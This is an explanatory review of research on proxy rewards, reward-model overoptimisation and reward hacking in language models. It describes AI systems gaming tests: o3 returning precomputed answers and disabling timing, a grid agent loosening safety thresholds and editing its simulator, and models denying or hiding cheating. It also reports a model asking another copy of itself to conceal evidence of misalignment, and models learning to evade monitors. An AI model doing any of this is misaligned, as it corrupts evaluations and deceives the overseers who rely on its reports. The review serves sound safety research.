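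The weights in an objective may have to be very wrong to do as much damage as leaving something out. In the example of happiness and beauty, where beauty can fall to −10, a proxy that gives happiness three times its proper weight reaches a total of 6.23, compared with the best possible 6.64. With a hundred times the proper weight, the total is still about 2.0, far better than the −5.7 that results from omitting beauty. The proxy would have to give happiness about 20,000 times its proper weight to push beauty to its lower bound. This protection depends on each extra unit of happiness requiring more resources than the last. If the resources required per unit were constant, a slight error in the weights could be enough to push beauty to that bound.

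Cross and colleagues also considered proxies that are accurate in almost every state. In their railway example, two switches have four settings between them. A proxy can be right about three settings and still give its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches, it could be right about all but one of roughly a million settings. For a continuous world, they proved that however accurate a proxy is, short of perfect, it can lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state, because its score may have a very narrow spike there. They emphasise that they proved only that such proxies exist, and they do not expect natural proxies to look like this. Their model contains no probability distribution over the proxies training might produce, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely such an error is.

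### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead asked how much a designer would have to tell an agent about human preferences to make its objective safe. They studied consequentialist objectives, which reward an agent only for outcomes, such as curing cancer, and not for particular actions, such as copying what a doctor does. A designer can use such an objective without knowing how to achieve the outcome, which makes it attractive but also means the agent may choose a method the designer never considered.

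Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. This reduces outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid this trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

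In the formal model, the designer first supplies a proxy reward function. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The researchers treat this as the designer's position before any AI is deployed.
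- The primordial value is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a goal that is unrelated to the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world in ways that leave little of what people value.

They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below a safety threshold that lies between the two. Their first theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

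I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r\* | The true reward function, which gives each outcome a value from −1 to 1 |
| r̂ | The proxy reward function that the agent maximises |
| I(r\*; r̂) | The mutual information between them, or how many bits the proxy conveys about the true reward |
| p | Attainability: the chance that an agent who knows the environment can produce a chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest |
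| V† | The safety threshold |
| V̄ | The primordial value |
| σ̄ | The standard deviation of the true reward that results from optimising the unrelated goal |
| D(a ‖ b) | The KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, which is a log₂(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)] |

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what the environment makes attainable.

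A simple case shows why the bound has two factors. Outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being good, with a reward of 1, and otherwise has a reward of 0. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which group is attainable. The agent finds out, then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. A proxy with no information about preferences would lead it to a good outcome 1% of the time. To raise this to 50%, the proxy needs an average of at least 2.3 bits about each group, which corresponds to the factor D. Because the designer doesn't know which group the agent will face, and the rewards in one group reveal nothing about those in another, the proxy needs this information for all million groups, which is the factor 1 ÷ p.

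### What the numbers depend on

A million groups at 2.3 bits each make about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a third of a megabyte. The general theorem gives a lower minimum for this example, about 1.1 million bits. It adds half the standard deviation of the reward to the primordial value of 0.01, which makes the baseline term (V̄ + σ̄/2) about 0.06. With a baseline term of 0.01, a safety threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million, the theorem also requires about 2.3 million bits. Other inputs give very different answers:

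| Safety threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a thousand | 290 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | One in a million | 0.71 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | One in a million | 0.03 megabytes |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | One in a million | 0.03 megabytes |

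The minimum amount of information a safe objective needs depends most on attainability, to which it is inversely proportional. Reducing the baseline term a hundredfold multiplies this minimum by only 2.4. The conclusion that the minimum is prohibitively large therefore depends mainly on the value used for attainability, which nobody has measured.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for the coding agent: specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it completely. If optimising an unrelated goal leads to a perfect outcome once in a trillion attempts and to zero reward otherwise, then with a safety threshold of 0.5, D is only about 9.5 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, the baseline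 term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

The independence of rewards is also a limitation, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. If rewards are independent, learning that people dislike one blackout reveals nothing about whether they would dislike another. Their second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching a cell rather than an exact outcome.

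They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the agent is no more likely to be able to reach the cell than any single outcome in it. But the argument is doubtful when the environment settles details that nobody cares about. Suppose each outcome for the energy grid includes 40 such details, like whether a particular customer phones on Monday or Tuesday, and the environment settles each one as if by tossing a coin. The attainability of any exact outcome is then at most about one in a trillion, and the first theorem requires about 320 gigabytes. If a cell contains all the versions in which the grid performs equally well, and a capable agent can always reach that cell, the second theorem requires only 2.3 bits. The designer may need much more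 than this minimum, but the theorem does not prove that.

The other independence assumption conflicts with a later paper by the same researchers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that the state of the world usually carries information about human preferences. People have changed their surroundings to suit themselves and continue to do so. Human preferences also evolved to fit the environment. For example, people want oxygen because they evolved in air that contains it. A capable agent could preserve much of what already exists, so attainable outcomes probably include more good ones than the first paper's model allows.

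### Feedback, training and human text

The bound also depends on the designer writing the whole objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with a million groups, if the agent could find the attainable group first and then ask the designer about outcomes, it would need information about only that group, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this kind of continual updating. Such updating requires a designer who can recognise a bad outcome from a description and an agent that keeps asking. An agent that fully maximises its current proxy may have no reason to ask, and may even resist changes to that proxy.

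Full maximisation is a strong assumption too. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a model with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they accept that a model deployed this way is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when it would to future work.

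Pretraining on human text may supply much of the information that the theorem requires, because the bound covers everything the proxy conveys about preferences, whether it comes from new human judgements or from text that people wrote for other reasons. A reward model built from a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of this information. If it has 100 billion weights stored in two bytes each, it occupies 200 gigabytes. A requirement of 0.29 megabytes would take up about one part in 700,000 of that space, but a requirement of 290 gigabytes would not fit. Nobody knows how much of a network's capacity holds information about preferences. The information also has to affect the reward: a language model may be able to explain why a blackout is bad, but that does not make its objective safe if the reward only counts outages.

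### When limited capability helps

The first theorem implies that a fully capable agent needs a detailed proxy to stay above the safety threshold. The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, shows that even a very crude proxy can help if the agent is limited enough. It starts from P₀, a distribution that gives equal probability to all the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the preferences. The agent then chooses a new distribution P to maximise

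λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the original distribution, and as λ rises it shifts probability towards policies with high proxy rewards. If some policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others, the theorem guarantees that, however few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy and some positive λ give a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value, which the researchers describe as doing better than no agent at all.

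The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple, a, of the true reward plus independent random noise. At λ = 0, the expected true reward increases with λ at a rate of a times the average variance in true reward among the policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough pressure λ must help, but the improvement may be tiny. If a is 0.01 and the policies' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, a pressure of 0.1 raises the expected true reward by only about 0.00001.

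The paper's abstract describes the outcomes as "valuable", which is more than the theorem proves. The theorem guarantees only an improvement of unknown size with one specially constructed proxy, and it does not determine which λ a developer should use with a real proxy. Random noise is also a milder error than the error in a proxy that rewards loosening safety thresholds. The theorem does show that an AI system can still be useful when it lacks information about preferences, since the same few bits can be too little for a powerful agent and enough for a weak one.

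### Suboptimal and catastrophic outcomes

Proving that an agent falls short of the best possible result does not prove that it does harm. In Neth's example, a rise from 4 to 4.25 is suboptimal because 6.64 was available, but people are still better off than before. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues therefore measure performance against the value that would result without the agent, which they call the baseline value, V∅.

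Doing worse than the baseline is still not enough for a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase does that. To measure how bad a loss is, they add the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

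V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

The baseline value is usually higher than the orthogonal value, and η is then the share of the difference between them that the agent destroys. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves around a 48-by-48 grid. Human activity has already brought it close to a desirable square and continues to move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0, and no result can exceed 10. An agent that achieves 9 is suboptimal but helpful. An agent that achieves 7 does harm but destroys only about 10% of the difference, and one that achieves 2 destroys about 74%.

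Minecraft, a computer game in which players build structures from blocks, provides a stronger illustration. Suppose a designer has spent a long time building a city and deploys an agent to help. If the agent leaves the world as a random arrangement of blocks, the city is gone, and the designer would reasonably call that a catastrophe. A designer who is terrified of spiders might consider a city of giant spider-shaped buildings even worse, but a random arrangement is very unlikely to produce one. This is why Marklund and colleagues prefer the orthogonal value to the worst possible value as the standard for catastrophe. People who worry about misalignment mostly expect an AI to destroy valuable things while pursuing something else, and only a malicious AI would aim for the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues use a more extreme standard, calling a proxy "catastrophic" if it drives human value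 to its lowest possible level.

One weakness of the definition is that the simplest distribution depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the shortest program describes the ideal city. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and argue that the problem does not arise in common ones, but their argument is informal.

They previously used a baseline like the primordial value, based on what a maximally competent agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. The same uncertainty affects the bound in their first paper. If pursuing an unrelated goal had less bad results than they assume, making the baseline term 0.25 rather than 0.01, the minimum information would fall by a factor of 11.

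## What happens when models are optimised harder against a proxy

Researchers can optimise a language model against a proxy and measure how the quality of its answers changes, instead of assuming a distribution of errors. Human judgements of quality are expensive, however, and the effects can be small, so accurately tracing one curve of quality against optimisation could take a very large number of comparisons.

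Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated the score from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion weights, as the true score. They collected 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model and marked the answer the gold model scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict these preferences. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

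All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family and are now several generations old, but later researchers still use the design.

### Measuring the pressure

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no weights, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure. To describe both methods on one scale, the researchers measured how far each had moved the distribution of answers from the original model's, using the KL divergence. For best-of-n they used the formula

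KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits. For n = 60,000, the largest number they tried, it is about 10 nats.

The derivation of the formula gives each possible answer a rank u, the share of the original model's answers that score lower. The original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

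Counting the best of 1,000 answers as log₂(1,000) bits of selection gives about 10 bits rather than 8.5. That figure assumes the winner comes from the top thousandth of all possible answers, but the best of 1,000 random answers does so only about 63% of the time.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time. Picking the best of a million makes the better answer almost certain, so the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 12.8. The formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to repeat an answer in n attempts, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

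### The rise and fall of the true score

As the pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gain in gold score, R:

| Method | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | R = d × (α − β × d) |
| Reinforcement learning | R = d × (α − β × ln d) |

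The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes the improvement.

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the model would have to write about 50 billion answers to each prompt before selection lost all its benefit. Reinforcement learning can lose its benefit much more easily. Its formula returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and in these experiments d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula held that far, a developer who trained for about three times as long as the best stopping point would end up with a slightly worse model than one given no reinforcement learning.

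The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They had more trouble finding a formula for reinforcement learning. The one they chose has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A divergence of 10 nats can therefore represent a lot of optimisation with one method and little with another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

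Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because the score would keep rising if the errors were of that kind. Heavy-tailed errors could stop the rise, but Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

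### Better proxies and larger models

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and after more optimisation. The constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's number of weights, so the researchers could predict the peak for one size of proxy from the results for other sizes.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones, which is the same amount of training, improved it substantially.

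Developers can also collect new comparisons during reinforcement learning and retrain the proxy. If they do this k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same each time, the formula implies an extra gain of β × d × ln k. Going from one round to ten would therefore add as much as going from ten to a hundred. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes. The model with 6 billion weights started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger model may just have been better at imitating human demonstrations, without applying more pressure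 to the proxy. With only two sizes the evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to treat a model's size as a measure of how hard it optimises.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons of paired answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model's probabilities. Because DPO has no separate proxy, one might hope it would avoid over-optimisation.

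*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs when models are trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. As the researchers let the models move further from their starting point, the share of summaries judged better rose and then fell. The models allowed to move furthest often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

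Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. A parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

This happens because the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the original model is equally likely to write A or B. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO's training penalty depends only on how the probabilities of A and B compare, and it is lowest whenever they are equal. It is therefore just as low for a model that writes A and B 0.1% of the time each and C the other 99.8% as for a model that writes A and B half the time each. Nothing in the data favours the second model, so training may move probability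 towards answers that nobody has judged, as all three methods did in a small simulation.

The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest did so less, and hardly at all with IPO. This may not count against the amplification claim, because in these methods one network serves as both the language model and the implicit proxy. A larger network is likely to be a better proxy as well, so the result may only repeat Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies can withstand more optimisation.

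### Sudden falls as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) separated the two effects by making agents more capable without changing the flaws in their rewards. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the less capable ones.

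In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent started behaving differently. For example, suppose a traffic controller is rewarded for average speed. A weak controller may be able to raise the average only by smoothing the flow of cars, which also shortens journeys. A more capable one might discover it can raise the average further by keeping waiting cars off the road. The reward was flawed from the start, but the weak controller never found a way to exploit it.

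This supports the amplification claim more directly than the language model experiments do. It is also a reason to be cautious about trusting a smooth curve, since tests on agents below the threshold may not reveal that a fall is coming. But the sharp falls occurred only in some cases, and the researchers knew what was wrong with each reward. The results therefore show that greater capability can make a harmless flaw harmful, but not how often this happens in real training.

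### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

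They derived the law from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Someone chooses which pairs to compare before seeing the prompt or knowing anything about the rewards. On average, the true reward then exceeds the original model's by at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

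K limits the improvement because the original model's choices are independent of the rewards, so they are only average in quality. A model within K nats of the original can exceed that average by at most σ√(2K), even if it is optimised with full knowledge of the rewards.

M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average result. Even a model that ranked all the compared answers perfectly could do no better than the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and that maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers. This works even if the people making the comparisons sometimes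 choose the worse answer.

Suppose p is 1% and the developer has 300,000 comparisons, so about 6,000 of the compared answers are relevant. The gain can then be at most 4.2 standard deviations, and increasing the divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise this limit. With 300 million comparisons, a thousand times as many, the figures are 5.6 standard deviations and 15.6 nats, so the maximum gain is only a third higher.

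Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence of about ln(pM). A smaller divergence misses possible improvements, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, the safe amount of optimisation grows only logarithmically with the amount of preference data, so ten times as many comparisons justify an extra 2.3 nats.

The method determines how restrictive that is. In best-of-n, an extra 2.3 nats of divergence allows ten times as many answers, so the number of answers can grow in proportion to the data. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the same budget applied there, a thousand times as much data would justify only about a third more training steps.

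### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts on coding, mathematics and other topics. The researchers paired these answers into as many as 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all of them. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, increased n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

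These peaks followed the law closely. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The law also fitted well when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a method that approximates ideal reinforcement learning by giving high-scoring answers more weight. It still held, though less closely, when they added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences.

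The evidence that the gains grow slowly is stronger than the evidence that they follow a square root. For the smallest proxies, a line in log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation and the square-root fit for 99.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the larger proxies. The researchers also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the data became more varied as well as more plentiful.

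Some assumptions behind the law are clearly false for language models. The gold scores were not normally distributed, and real answers resemble each other, so a judgement about one gives information about others. The model behind the law accounts for this resemblance only through p, which nobody has measured, and ignores what a proxy has learned about quality in pretraining. Real proxies may therefore withstand more optimisation than the formula implies.

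The law also limits the benefit of optimisation, but it does not predict the harm. In the proof, the ideal proxy gives an average score to every answer that nobody has compared. Extra optimisation against this proxy is useless but harmless, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's correction removes disappointment. A trained network instead estimates the quality of unfamiliar answers from features such as their length, and the gold score can fall when those estimates are wrong. How fast it falls depends on the network, so a developer cannot calculate it from the number of comparisons.

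### When the true score is also a proxy

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on human judgements, and it can make mistakes. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the prompt. With n = 10, the small proxy picked the correct answer, "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked a description of a tornado, and the gold score fell. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that lets water through and damages vehicles, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

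An experiment of this kind measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxy and the gold model may share errors because they are similar networks. If both overrate long answers, both scores rise as the answers get longer, and the researchers see an apparent improvement.

A falling gold score is better evidence of a problem than a rising one is of success. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in the judge shifts the whole gold-score curve up or down, so it cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. A bias that grew as the answers changed could produce that pattern.

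In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using another model to check each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then independently checked the same answers. On the medical questions, early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that a weak checker had newly credited. By the end, this had risen to 65%. With a strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weak checker also peaked on a separate medical benchmark after 200 training steps and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong checker kept improving.

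A strong checker did not solve the whole problem, because the list of criteria was incomplete. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before this training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A gold score based on the same list would have counted this as an improvement.

None of these losses is close to a catastrophe. On the medical benchmark, the model with the weak checker kept three quarters of its gain. Gao and colleagues note that their formulas imply unlimited optimisation would cause unlimited loss, but they did not observe this. A bad answer to a riddle also does little damage, however low its score. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

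## Whether stronger models misbehave more

If stronger models are more misaligned, they might misbehave more often, do more harm each time, or pursue one unwanted goal more consistently. One of these can rise while another falls. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and does £10 of damage each time, while its successor cheats on 1% but does £10,000 of damage each time. Over a thousand tasks, the first model does £1,000 of damage and its successor does £100,000. Consistency matters because steps towards a single goal build on each other, which unrelated mistakes rarely do.

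The reward-model experiments measure only the average quality of answers, so they cannot separate these quantities. To separate them, researchers have to look at what models do on individual tasks.

### How often models cheat

METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do, published some of the clearest early figures in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The report concentrates on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing mechanism.

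METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it cheated every time. METR suggests several reasons for the difference: on RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, the tasks may have been harder, and different software connected the model to them. Because the cheating rate varies so much with the choice of tasks, a comparison between two models means little unless both attempt the same ones.

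These rates may be well below the true ones. METR tried two ways of finding cheating in another model's runs, checking unusually high scores and having a language model read the records. Together the two methods found five real cases, but only two of the five were found by both.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat:

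| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease | 14 of 20 |

With only 20 runs each, these differences could easily be chance. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the cheating, at least on some tasks. When METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked whether it matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. It may still have treated the task as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, even though the testers were paid for high scores. But the testers also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

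A year later, cheating prevented METR from measuring a model's abilities at all. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
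|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not think the model was much better at software and research than its best rivals, so greater ability alone is a poor explanation for its record rate of detected cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

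### Comparing stronger and weaker models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without breaking a set of rules, and an automated monitor searched the records for forbidden actions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. All five cheated at least some of the time. AISI concluded that the details of training affect cheating substantially. Five models are too few to rule out a modest link between ability and cheating.

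Larger comparisons disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero (2026) reviewed them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no model can pass honestly, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding projects, more capable models cheated less. The review describes these results as "mixed", even though the institute has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous.

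Task difficulty could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model cheats on a fifth of the tasks it cannot do honestly and on none of the others. If it can do half of a fixed set of tasks, it cheats on 10% of them. A better version that can do 80% cheats on only 4%. But users may then give the better version harder work, half of which it cannot do, and the rate returns to 10%, even though the model's tendency to cheat when stuck never changed. Rogero cites evidence of this from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that do not cheat on the standard version of a task may start cheating again on a harder one.

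General ability is also an indirect measure of optimisation pressure, which is the subject of the amplification claim. Comparing models by how much reinforcement learning they received is more direct. Thaman found that models with more of this training cheated more often, although such models may differ in other ways too. Axel Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, avoided that problem by following a single model as its training progressed. As Rogero describes the study, they fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the scoring program would reward, then examined what it did when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the scoring program would reward, and did so more as training continued. This supports amplification more directly than the comparisons between models do, but it shows only what one model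 favoured in constructed conflicts, not how often it cheated in use.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, proposed an explanation for why reward hacking might get worse as models improve. A reward compresses many things people care about into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Strong optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. They expect models to progress from padding their answers, to inventing reasoning, to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with tests and tools. The comparisons of how often models cheat do not clearly show that stronger models cheat more. Rogero's finding that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways fits the explanation better.

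### What a lower rate would mean

Detected cheating may fall because undetected cheating has replaced it. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also favour cheating that the monitor misses. METR cites experiments in which strong optimisation against a monitor led models to evade it instead of becoming honest. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program, then repairing them. This removes opportunities to cheat without teaching the model to hide its cheating, but any faults the monitor misses remain.

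METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, because if OpenAI could detect overt cheating, it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Observed rates of misbehaviour are hard to interpret, since both a high rate and a very low one can be a reason for concern. METR says outside investigators therefore need access to a developer's internal systems, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a way to check whether training is suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

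Models' own accounts are limited evidence of whether they cheated. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the forbidden action. On Thaman's benchmark, however, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. A monitor that reads reasoning may therefore work better on some tasks than on others.

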